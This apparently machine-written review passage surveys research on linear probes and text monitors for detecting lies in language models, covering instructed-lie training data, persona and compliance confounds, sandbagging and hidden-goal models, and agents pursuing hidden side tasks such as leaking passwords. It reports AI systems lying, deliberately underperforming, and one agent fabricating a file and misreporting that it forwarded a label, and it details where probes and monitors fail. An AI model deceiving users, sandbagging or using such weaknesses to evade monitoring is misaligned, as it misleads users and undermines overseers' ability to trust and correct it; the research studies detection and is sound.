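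Much of the disagreement comes from differences in study design. Probes trained only on affirmative statements tend to fail on negated ones, especially in weaker models and early layers, while probes trained on both tend not to. Haller and colleagues' results are also compatible with the transfer Bao and colleagues found, because Bao and colleagues tested transfer only between clearly worded sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's failures are harder to explain. Their model was larger than the 13-billion-parameter one in which Bao and colleagues found transfer on most topics, so size alone can't explain them. But they looked only at the last nine of 60 layers, whereas Bao and colleagues chose the layer that best separated true and false statements, which in the smaller models was the 12th or 13th.

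### What simple facts leave open

Likelihood cannot fully explain what the better probes detect in clearly worded statements of a single fact, at least in capable models and suitable layers. Topic, the choice of individual words and the presence of "not" cannot fully explain it either, provided that the researchers balanced their data and trained the probes on both affirmative and negated sentences. However, the signal weakens when the wording is unfamiliar or the fact is hard for the model to recall.

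Common belief is much harder to exclude. To train a probe, researchers need statements that they can label with confidence and that the model has probably learned, and almost every such statement is also widely accepted. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that would fit this kind of data as well as truth does, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Marks and Tegmark concede that their statements can't separate truth from common belief or verifiability. Ying and colleagues label the fictional statement "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, and probes trained on empirical facts transfer to such sentences. Either a general truth direction or a direction for agreement with the relevant texts would explain this transfer.

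The distinction matters when researchers reuse truth probes as lie detectors, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* calls for training data that separates truth from such confounding concepts. Including statements that are false but widely believed is an obvious first step, but it is not enough by itself. TruthfulQA consists largely of such material, and the probe that Liu and colleagues trained on it did little better than chance on other data.

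## Deception probes trained on instructed lies

A truth probe classifies the content of a statement, whereas a deception probe has to detect something about the model that makes the statement. Models seldom lie without a reason, so researchers usually collect examples by telling a model to lie. The instruction then serves as the label, so the examples need no separate labeling. But the instruction and the lie always occur together, so a probe can do well by detecting either one, as with the imaginary lie probe described earlier.

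### The instructed-pair probe

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe trained on instructed lies could catch Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct deceiving people in more realistic situations. The training method comes from Zou and colleagues (2023). One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and another tells it to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers write the same factual statement into the model's reply to each prompt. They then train a logistic regression to predict, from the activation at each token of the reply, which prompt the model was given. To score a new response, they average the probe's output over the response's tokens.

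The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains that this prevents the probe from learning from the truth of the finished sentence. A reply that stops at "The blue whale is the" could still turn out true or false, so the probe never reads a completed lie. The two groups also contain exactly the same replies, which strictly controls for topic and vocabulary. The only systematic difference left is one word of the instruction and whatever the model does in response to it.

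Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a second probe on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The test scenarios included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, known as sandbagging. They report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses. They called such probes promising but not yet good enough to serve as a defence.

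In an online summary of the work, the researchers added two caveats about these numbers. When GPT-4o read the transcripts and judged whether Llama had been deceptive, it did about as well as the probe, even though they had spent more effort on improving the probe. The probe's scores were also far lower on ordinary chat than on the test scenarios, which they took as a sign that it may partly detect text *about* deception. If so, the false positive rate on ordinary chat is a poor guide to how often the probe will flag an honest answer in a conversation about insider trading.

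Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) replicated the method in *Did you lie?* and could match the published recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The threshold should have come from the average score of each ordinary chat response, but the code used the 99th percentile of individual token scores pooled across all those responses. With the corrected threshold, recall on the role-play test set fell from 96 to 73.2 percent. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

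### Intent or instruction

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, varying the factual statements, the tokens, the layer, and the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in the probes' performance, and no other factor explained more than 2.7 percent. On Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the wording explained 71.0 percent.

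Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive, regardless of the particular statement. The result is equally consistent with a probe that mostly encodes the instruction, because changing the instruction should then change the probe more than anything else does.

On ten datasets covering other kinds of deception, probes trained with the default instructions averaged an AUROC of 0.689. They scored only 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they say without pressure. A pair of instructions about lying under pressure raised this to 0.697. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but that figure is optimistic because the pairs were chosen using the test results. A single pair chosen in advance averaged 0.721. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.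 The activations therefore contain something that separates honest from deceptive answers within each dataset, but probes trained on the instruction pairs mostly fail to detect it, and it may differ between datasets.

### True and false answers under the same persona

Testing whether a probe detects the intent to deceive or the instruction to lie requires honest and dishonest answers given under the same prompt. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues built such a test by writing system prompts for 15 characters who reject established facts. Five are modern types, such as a flat-earther; five come from fiction, such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*; and five are historical, such as a medieval physician. A typical prompt reads "You are a staunch flat-earther" and doesn't tell the model how to answer. They asked each character roughly 100 yes-or-no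 questions on which the character's beliefs are wrong.

Three models answered every question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. After filtering and human review, 8,916 answers remained. Von Klinski and colleagues scored them with eight earlier lie-detection methods, one of them in two versions.

In this first form, the test has the same flaw as the training data. Every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false answer follows a persona prompt, so the system prompt alone predicts the label perfectly. Most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B, but a probe that only detected role-play would also have done well.

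The second form removes this cue by putting both answers after the same persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues took the true answer that the model had given as an assistant and placed it after the persona prompt, where the false answer already was, as if the flat-earther had said that the Earth is round. The instructed-pair probe's score dropped from 0.862 to 0.438. The score of a probe from Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's reply to the follow-up question "Did you lie?", dropped from 0.901 to 0.328.

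Transplanting an answer into a context where the model would never have written it is not enough to cause the collapse. Von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the assistant prompt, so that the false answers were the transplanted ones. The instructed-pair probe scored 0.819 there and the follow-up probe 0.991. The direction of the transplant matters because the true answer is unexpected and goes against the instructions only after the persona prompt.

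### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Three further datasets set truth against one suspected confound at a time.

The test for likelihood uses a quiz that awards the model points for wrong answers. After many rounds of mostly wrong answers, the model assigns the next wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in every test pair. In the original persona data, the true answer was more probable in 83.1 percent of pairs.

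The persona-belief set uses characters who hold a false belief. For example, Nora believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt allows the reply to agree or disagree with her. The false answer, 13, then matches Nora's belief, but no instruction requires the model to give it.

In the compliance example, the task is to compute 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but breaks the formatting rule, while "[11]" follows the rule but is wrong. Other items require parentheses, so the bracket type alone doesn't reveal the label.

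These are the AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for the new probe and six of the earlier ones, where a high score means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones:

| Training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or dishonest instruction (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instruction (Zou) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
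| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

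Only one earlier probe scored above chance on compliance. It was built from the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?", and it scored 0.956 on compliance but only 0.196 on the persona answers with separate prompts. For the other earlier probes, following or breaking a formatting rule evidently changes the score more than getting a sum right or wrong does.

The table only partly supports compliance as an explanation for the failures under a shared persona. Compliance could explain them because a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is also disobeying the prompt. But the DolusChat probe did worst on compliance and still held up almost perfectly under a shared persona, at 0.901. The follow-up probe did similarly on the three confound tests, and even better on likelihood, but fell to 0.328 under a shared persona.

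The training data can't be the whole explanation either. The two instruction-based probes were trained on nearly the same pairs and differ mainly in statistical method and layer. On Llama, the probe from Zou and colleagues performed much better with a shared persona than the one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. On Gemma 3 27B, the Zou probe scored 0.201 and the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.613. Results from only one of these models could therefore have supported the wrong conclusion about which method is more robust in general.

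### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows in a simple game how a probe comes to reverse its ranking. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. Let $t$ be the true bit and $a$ the answer that the rules prescribe. With an ally, $a = t$ in every case. A researcher who trains a probe for truth on conversations with allies therefore gets exactly the same probe as one who trains for the prescribed answer. With a rival, $a = 1 - t$, so the two possible readings of this one probe must satisfy

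$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{rival}}(a) = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{rival}}(t).$$

A truth probe that scores near 0 is thus a nearly perfect probe for the prescribed answer. Readers can easily mistake such a score for evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both scored 1.000 on the same activations.

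The equation doesn't imply that a probe will track the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the ally-trained probes still ranked the truth correctly, at 0.815 and 0.969. What a probe tracks can even depend on which data the researcher fits it to. For one wording of the prompt, two probes that were both perfect on allies scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. Jayabahu notes that the prompt states the bit outright, so the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of it. The mixed training set was also about twice as large.

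Ordinary truth data resembles the conversations with allies. When a user asks for a fact, a true statement is correct and also does what the user asked, so a probe can fit the labels by detecting either property.

### A probe trained with the confounds broken

Von Klinski and colleagues built their new probe from simple true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, and from questions that separate the two properties. In one example, the system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest and "No" deceptive, although the model gives "No" more than 99 percent of the probability. On Llama, the probe scored 0.976 under a shared persona. The activations therefore carry a linear signal that follows the facts even when the persona and the instructions favour a false answer.

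The extra questions account for less of this success than one might expect. Von Klinski and colleagues changed one component at a time, starting from a probe that reads the last word of a plain statement:

| Version | Shared persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statements, read at the last word | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the end-of-turn marker instead | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements placed in a chat | 0.885 | 0.105 |
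| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the improvement under a shared persona came from reading a different token. The forced-opposite questions added another 0.09 and were the only change that fixed compliance.

The perfect scores on the three confound tests are weak evidence of general robustness, because the probe's training data pitted truth against compliance and likelihood in much the same way. Von Klinski and colleagues themselves say these scores are unsurprising. The persona result is more informative, since no persona appeared in training, but it varied across personas and models. The probe did worst on fictional characters, and on Gemma 3 it scored 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The DolusChat probe beat it on that model, with an average of 0.934 against 0.900. Almost all the questions also concern common knowledge, so these tests can't separate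 truth from widespread belief any better than the simple factual statements could.

There are probably other confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 under a shared persona. If those three confounds explained the failures, the probe should have passed the shared-persona test too. The model may answer "Did you lie?" from the character's point of view, and being a flat-earther may involve more than having one false belief about a sum.

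It is unclear whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the default assistant says when it has no incentive to lie, arguing that users receive the same false content whether or not the persona believes it. Cooney and colleagues point out that a role-playing model may sincerely adopt the false belief and so not be lying. On that view, a deception probe that didn't flag the flat-earther would be working correctly. The low scores under a shared persona show that several probes detect falsehood poorly, but it is less clear whether they show that the probes detect deceit poorly. The compliance test doesn't have this ambiguity, because nobody in the prompt believes that 7 + 6 is 11.

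Ying and colleagues placed true and false statements after the instruction to be a dishonest person and counted the *true* ones as lies, because these go against what the user expects. Probes trained on ordinary facts were close to chance on this set, and a probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary facts. Their jointly trained probe did well on this set too, but to do so it has to rank true statements below false ones here and above them in most other sets. A score that depends only on factual truth cannot do both, so the probe must also be using something else, such as whether a statement meets expectations.

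### False statements that deceive nobody

A deception detector should ignore falsehoods that don't mislead anyone. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran both probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues on such responses, labelling them all honest. Some were sarcastic, and others came from a game of "wrong answers only". In another set, the model played an actor rehearsing a line, such as a student's made-up excuse for late work.

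Both probes flagged between 87 and 100 percent of the sarcastic answers, the wrong answers and the recited lines. They flagged fewer than 36 percent of the answers when the model spoke as a visiting alien, or when it paraphrased or translated someone else's deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96 percent of the answers, but the instructed-pair probe flagged only 4 percent.

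Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes respond to role-play, false content or talk of deception rather than to an intent to deceive. The sarcastic answers, quiz answers and recited lines don't show which of these explanations is right, because a probe for statements the model knows to be false could flag all three kinds of response. It could also flag the rehearsal, where the prompt tells the model that the student's excuse is a fabrication. Talk of deception can't be the full explanation, because the translations set off the probes less often than the recitals did. However, the example paraphrases and translations include sentences of neutral commentary, which may lower a score averaged over the whole response. All of these rates depend on the threshold, and a real lie might still score higher than a sarcastic remark.

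### From one kind of lie to another

In an online forum post, one researcher trained new probes separately on the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging datasets released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, then tested each probe on the other two datasets. Across five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each model's average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset used for training. On the other datasets, the average was 0.468 over all 30 combinations of model, training set and test set.

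The average near 0.5 hides strong effects in opposite directions. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging answers in reverse in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Format is an obvious possible explanation, because the role-play data consists of free dialogue and the sandbagging data of multiple-choice answers. Within the sandbagging set, probes achieved almost perfect separation even on the smallest model, which also hints at a shortcut. The experiment doesn't contradict the original results on the 70-billion-parameter model, because the small models were processing answers that the large one had written and the post doesn't test probes trained on the instructed pairs.

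Probes on the large model fail on other data, though. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four open-weight models produced themselves. In its hardest part, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has shown that it does. A probe trained on instruction pairs and read at layer 20 of Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked these lies well, but caught none at a threshold that flags 1 percent of ordinary answers.

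A probe can rank replies well on this dataset without detecting deception. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore isolated 190 replies with identical wording, 78 of them lies and 112 honest. They compared each direction's AUROC on these replies with the range of AUROCs from 1,000 random directions. On Llama, their main directions built from honest and deceptive role-play scored within that range at the middle layer. Another direction, built from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can answer, all followed by the same denial, separated the identical replies on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The wording of the replies can't explain this separation, but the questions that led to the lies still differ from those that led to the honest denials.

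Lies are even harder to detect in models that acquire a hidden behaviour through training rather than from a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 such models and used the models' written reasoning to check that they knew what they were denying. The instructed-pair probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from a threshold that didn't suit the new data. One of the trained behaviours was a secret belief about the user's gender. The probe also did poorly when a prompt produced this behaviour, so training alone can't explain its failure there.

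Broader training data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, balanced the labels and controlled for length. They trained larger probes that combine several layers and tokens, and report that these succeed in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found little signal. In one test, two models deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, a probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. In another test, which compared goals within a single model, probes distinguished the true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The first test controls for wording and the second for general differences between models, so neither confound can easily explain both results. It is less clear whether the data or the probes produced the improvement,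 since Hollinsworth and colleagues changed both.

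## Whether misconduct probes know more than the text shows

GPT-4o's results on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' transcripts showed that a reader can sometimes match a deception probe using the text alone. When that happens, a high probe score is no evidence that the probe detects a hidden intention. The probe may still be useful, since running it takes much less compute than having a second language model read every transcript. Only a comparison with a good reader can show whether a probe detects anything beyond what the text reveals.

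### What a fair text baseline needs

The usual text-only baseline for misconduct is a second language model, called a monitor or judge, that reads a transcript and rates how suspicious it is. It should score the same steps as the probe against the same labels, but this can be hard to arrange. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues had several models rate the actions of AI agents that sometimes pursued a hidden task. When Claude Opus 5.5 was the monitor, its provider's safety filter blocked about half of the hidden-task steps in one agent's transcripts and about 5 percent of the other steps. Counting the blocked steps as innocent put the monitor's AUROC at or below chance, and leaving them out would have meant testing it on fewer than half of the hidden-task steps. The researchers therefore gave the blocked steps the highest suspicion score, which is sensible but leaves the monitor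 with no usable threshold at a false positive rate of 1 percent.

The baseline also needs as much tuning as the probe. A team from EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026. One track gave detectors access to the suspect model's activations and output probabilities, and the other did not. The organisers' text judge had an average AUROC of 0.758, and their three baseline probes scored between 0.565 and 0.644. The team raised the text score to 0.926 with a small judge model that answered the user's question before seeing the reply, then listed the reply's factual claims, and then decided whether the reply was deceptive. A probe with an AUROC of 0.85 on this data would have scored well above the organisers' text judge but below the team's.

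A strong reader can also draw on knowledge that the transcript doesn't contain. The same team collected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong. They paired every question with the same reply, in which the model apologises and says it doesn't know. The reply is false for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three judge models still distinguished the false replies from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by inferring from their own knowledge which questions Gemma could answer. Predicting the label from whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question correctly gave an AUROC of about 0.82. A reader could have detected some of the lies among Al Zami and colleagues' identically worded replies from the questions in the same way.

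Text classifiers can also learn shortcuts. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested classifiers that detect sandbagging from numerical representations of the text. The classifiers caught 89 percent of deceptive answers when the data mixed several models, but only 2 percent when all the answers came from the same model, because they had learned to recognise which model wrote each answer. Such a classifier is useless as a monitor but still a good baseline, because a probe with the same score on the mixed data could have relied on the same shortcut.

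### Removing the evidence from the text

Researchers can also test a probe by removing text that reveals the misconduct, such as a system prompt that requests it or written reasoning in which the model describes it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* does this for probes that detect sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Filtering out the revealing text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Researchers routinely filter transcripts this way when they evaluate monitors that read a model's output, so comparing a probe tested on unfiltered text with a monitor tested on filtered text favours the probe.

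*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Removing the most predictive words lowered their AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so something in the remaining text still separated the two groups, but the probes now usually scored benign requests as more malicious than malicious ones.

Filtering can remove legitimate signal along with the words. If a model settles on a wrong answer while it reasons, the decision may be clearest in its activations during that reasoning, and a filter that removes the reasoning also removes those activations. Deleting a system prompt is more drastic because it removes the model's reason for answering wrongly, which may leave no intention to detect. A drop in the probe's performance after filtering shows that the probe depended on the removed passages, but not whether it was detecting the words themselves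 or the model's response to them.

Models trained to misbehave without mentioning it avoid this difficulty, because there is nothing to filter out. On such models, the probes in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on the unfiltered transcripts, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. These results are stronger evidence than the filtering results against the claim that probes detect more than the text shows, provided that the trained models have an intention a probe could detect.

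Some probes depend less on the reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested theirs on agents' transcripts with and without the agents' earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning changed the AUROC by less than 0.02 for the largest Nemotron-3 model, and the probes did better without it on the two smaller ones. Only 5.5 percent of the probes' training transcripts contained any reasoning, so they had little chance to learn to rely on it.

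### What a probe adds to a reader

Two detectors with the same AUROC may catch different cases. A more direct test is therefore to give a monitor the probe's output and measure how much it improves. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, compare a monitor that can see the probe's readings for each token with one that can't:

$$\text{boost} = \text{performance with text and probe} - \text{performance with text alone}.$$

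They describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

The contest results suggest something similar. The EleutherAI team's final detector scored 0.945 with internal access and 0.926 without it, and the team that overtook them on the last day scored roughly 0.97 and 0.95. On one of the six combinations of model and dataset, internal access lowered the EleutherAI score from 0.923 to 0.905. Much of the average gain may not have come from a probe, because the detector used a linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check. For every example, it also asked the suspect model whether its own reply had been honest and compared the probabilities of "no" and "yes". The team had trained more than ten probes, but these often fell to chance or reversed their ranking on new data.

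### Probes and monitors on the same steps

The strongest result in favour of probes comes from *Telling FIBS*. Its agents carry out ordinary computer tasks, and in some episodes they are also told to pursue a side task that the user didn't ask for, such as leaking passwords. A judge that knows the side task decides whether the action at each step serves it. Every step from the first such action onward counts as positive, and all other steps, including every step in honest episodes, count as negative. The probes were trained on the conversations in the FIBS dataset and not on the agents' transcripts.

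To score each step with these probes, the researchers append a question, such as "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?", and fill in the answer "Yes." in one copy and "No." in another. The score is the difference between the probe's outputs on the two copies, so anything in the context that affects both equally cancels out. The monitors read the transcript up to the same step, without the agent's reasoning or system prompt, and give a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

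On BashArena, one of two test environments, one of the larger probes, called EFC, beat every monitor on the steps that both had scored. Recall here is the share of positive steps caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent:

| Agent | Monitor | AUROC, monitor | AUROC, probe | Recall, monitor | Recall, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 0.980 | 35% | 73% |
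| Qwen3.5-397B | The agent itself | 0.957 | 0.980 | 42% | 73% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.972 | 51% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | The agent itself | 0.866 | 0.972 | none | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 48% | 92% |
| Kimi K3 | The agent itself | 0.978 | 0.991 | 76% | 92% |

A third monitor, GPT-6.1 Sol, had AUROCs between 0.924 and 0.957 and caught nothing at this threshold.

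The gaps in recall are much wider than the gaps in AUROC, partly because the monitors' scores are coarse. When Nemotron-3 Ultra monitored itself, it gave the top score of 100 to 1.03 percent of the negative steps. Even the strictest threshold therefore exceeded the 1 percent limit on false positives, so its recall at that limit was zero. The probes' lead is also less consistent on SHADE-Arena, the other environment. At a false positive rate of 5 percent, Claude Haiku 5.5 caught 88.9 percent of Nemotron-3 Ultra's positive steps there, and the best probe caught 78.9 percent. At 1 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1 percent of Kimi K3's positive steps, and the best probe caught 64.5 percent.

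The wording of the appended question also matters. On BashArena, asking about a hidden side task raised the probes' AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on Qwen3.5-397B and Nemotron-3 Ultra, compared with asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not request. The EFC probe leads Claude Haiku 5.5 by only 0.004 and 0.005 on these two agents. The researchers chose the more specific question after comparing the options on the same transcripts, and the probe would probably have trailed Haiku on AUROC with the general one. Its lead on Kimi K3 depends less on the wording, since it scored at least 0.97 there with every question.

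The probe could have beaten the monitors without detecting anything absent from the agents' behaviour. The judge labels each step from its visible text and tool calls, so anyone who knows the side task can recognise the positive steps. The monitors are not told the side task, but the agent acted on a system prompt that spells it out. If that prompt is still in the model's context when the probe is applied, the probe has indirect access to text that the monitors are not given.

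Detecting the prompt alone would not have been enough. On BashArena, more than half of the negative steps come from side-task episodes, before the agent's first action toward the side task. A probe that responded only to the prompt would rank these steps as high as the positive ones, for an AUROC of about 0.7. But a probe could combine the instruction with the visible action, as a reader of both would. The model's own answer to the appended question is a useful control because it depends on the same context. In both environments, at a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best probe for each agent caught more positive steps than the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" did.

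### Lies that a transcript may not reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on falsehoods that they consider impossible to identify from the transcript alone, though this description fits some of the tests better than others. In one test, models developed in China answer politically sensitive questions, and the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the labels by reading the answers and rating how false they were, so a reader without the same censorship can identify these falsehoods from the text. In another test, a hint makes a model abandon an exam answer it had given ten times out of ten. A reader who knows the subject has good evidence that the new answer is false, because a capable model's consistent answer is usually right.

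The tests with hidden goals, described earlier, are more convincing because the transcript of the denial doesn't contain the answer. Across eight models with different goals, the probes had a median AUROC of 0.908, but the models' own probabilities for the two possible answers to a follow-up question had a median of 0.913. Apparently, one can obtain the answer without a probe.

### What the labels mean

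Even if a probe beats every reader, that result shows only that it predicts the label. To evaluate a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently call deceptive or honest, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have enough of these. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, researchers have to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve.

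Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out may have learned that whining gets it into the garden. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may likewise not be trying to mislead Alice. Researchers can test this by changing what the target seems to believe and checking whether the behaviour adapts, but each case needs a separate investigation.

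Role-play raises a different doubt, because a model that treats an exchange as fiction may not be trying to deceive anyone. In one prompt from the MASK benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but added novelistic descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and racing pulse. When asked who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed that the author worked in AI safety or engineering.

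A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, its claim to be Qwen was honest, but a researcher who compared the claim with the model's usual answer would have labelled it a lie.

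These doubts affect the comparison with text monitors. If the examples labelled deceptive are really role-play, a probe that identifies them better than any reader does detects something readers miss, but it may be a sign of role-play. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether such a probe would work on strategic deception, though they don't claim it would fail.

### Looking for better labels

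Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds and judge them useful but insufficient. One is to label examples using the model's written reasoning. If the reasoning states a plan to deceive, the label is hard to dispute. But then every example labelled deceptive contains explicit talk of deception, and deception that the model doesn't put into words is labelled honest. A probe that only recognised talk of deception would get a perfect score. The filtering experiments test for this weakness.

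Hollinsworth and colleagues instead try to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. They train mostly on statements that contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so the labels don't depend on a guess about the model's beliefs. But a careful reader could spot the same falsehoods, so only the later tests can show whether the probes learned anything beyond what such a reader could see.

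Cooney and colleagues designed their 13 test models so that they could verify what the models believed. They first surveyed seven families of existing test models and found limited evidence that those models believed the opposite of what they said. The developers of one set of sandbagging models had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The probes in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* may likewise have scored near chance on sandbagging because training never gave the models an intention to sandbag.

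The new models cover seven hidden behaviours, such as treating every user as female or deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. For each behaviour, a model with a system prompt describing it answered about 2,000 questions designed around it. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses, and the model was then trained on them without the prompt. The training data included only examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the belief.

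Training on such reasoning could have taught the models to write about a belief without holding it, so Cooney and colleagues also looked for effects on new tasks. One task was to translate a sentence whose French grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The models built on Qwen 3.5 27B used the gender they had been trained to assume in 60 percent of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 27B did so in 78 percent. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94 percent of new maths questions.

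On these 13 models, a judge that could read the reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82, while the probe that reads the answer to "Did you lie?" reached 0.65. Cooney and colleagues caution that their selection favours the judge, because they accepted only beliefs that were visible in the reasoning. They also point out that the whole approach is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A collection of verified lies therefore contains only those that some method can already catch.

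The labels remain uncertain, for example in the maths models. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probe on these models, it separated false denials of the hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. They argue that a maths model may not believe it has the goal when someone just asks about it, and they found that the score rose to 0.93 once the context included an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is compatible with the 94 percent if the belief becomes active only when there is a maths problem to fail. But then the original denials may not have been lies, in which case the low score isn't evidence against the probe. One could excuse almost any miss this way, so the argument needs independent evidence about the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for it with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

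In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoid the question of belief by comparing an agent's report with the record of what it did. In one case, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent created its own file under the original name, sent it, and told the user it had forwarded the printable label. The report is misleading whatever the agent intended, although it could still be a reflex in Smith and colleagues' sense.

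The probes in *AgentDecept* read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash, which took no part in the tasks and only processes the finished transcripts. Its activations can't contain the original agent's intentions, so any success by the probes would reflect what a reader can infer from the text. Training probes of the same design, on the same steps and labels, for both the agent and a second model that rereads its transcripts would therefore provide a strict text-only baseline.

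## Probes for whether a model knows it is being tested

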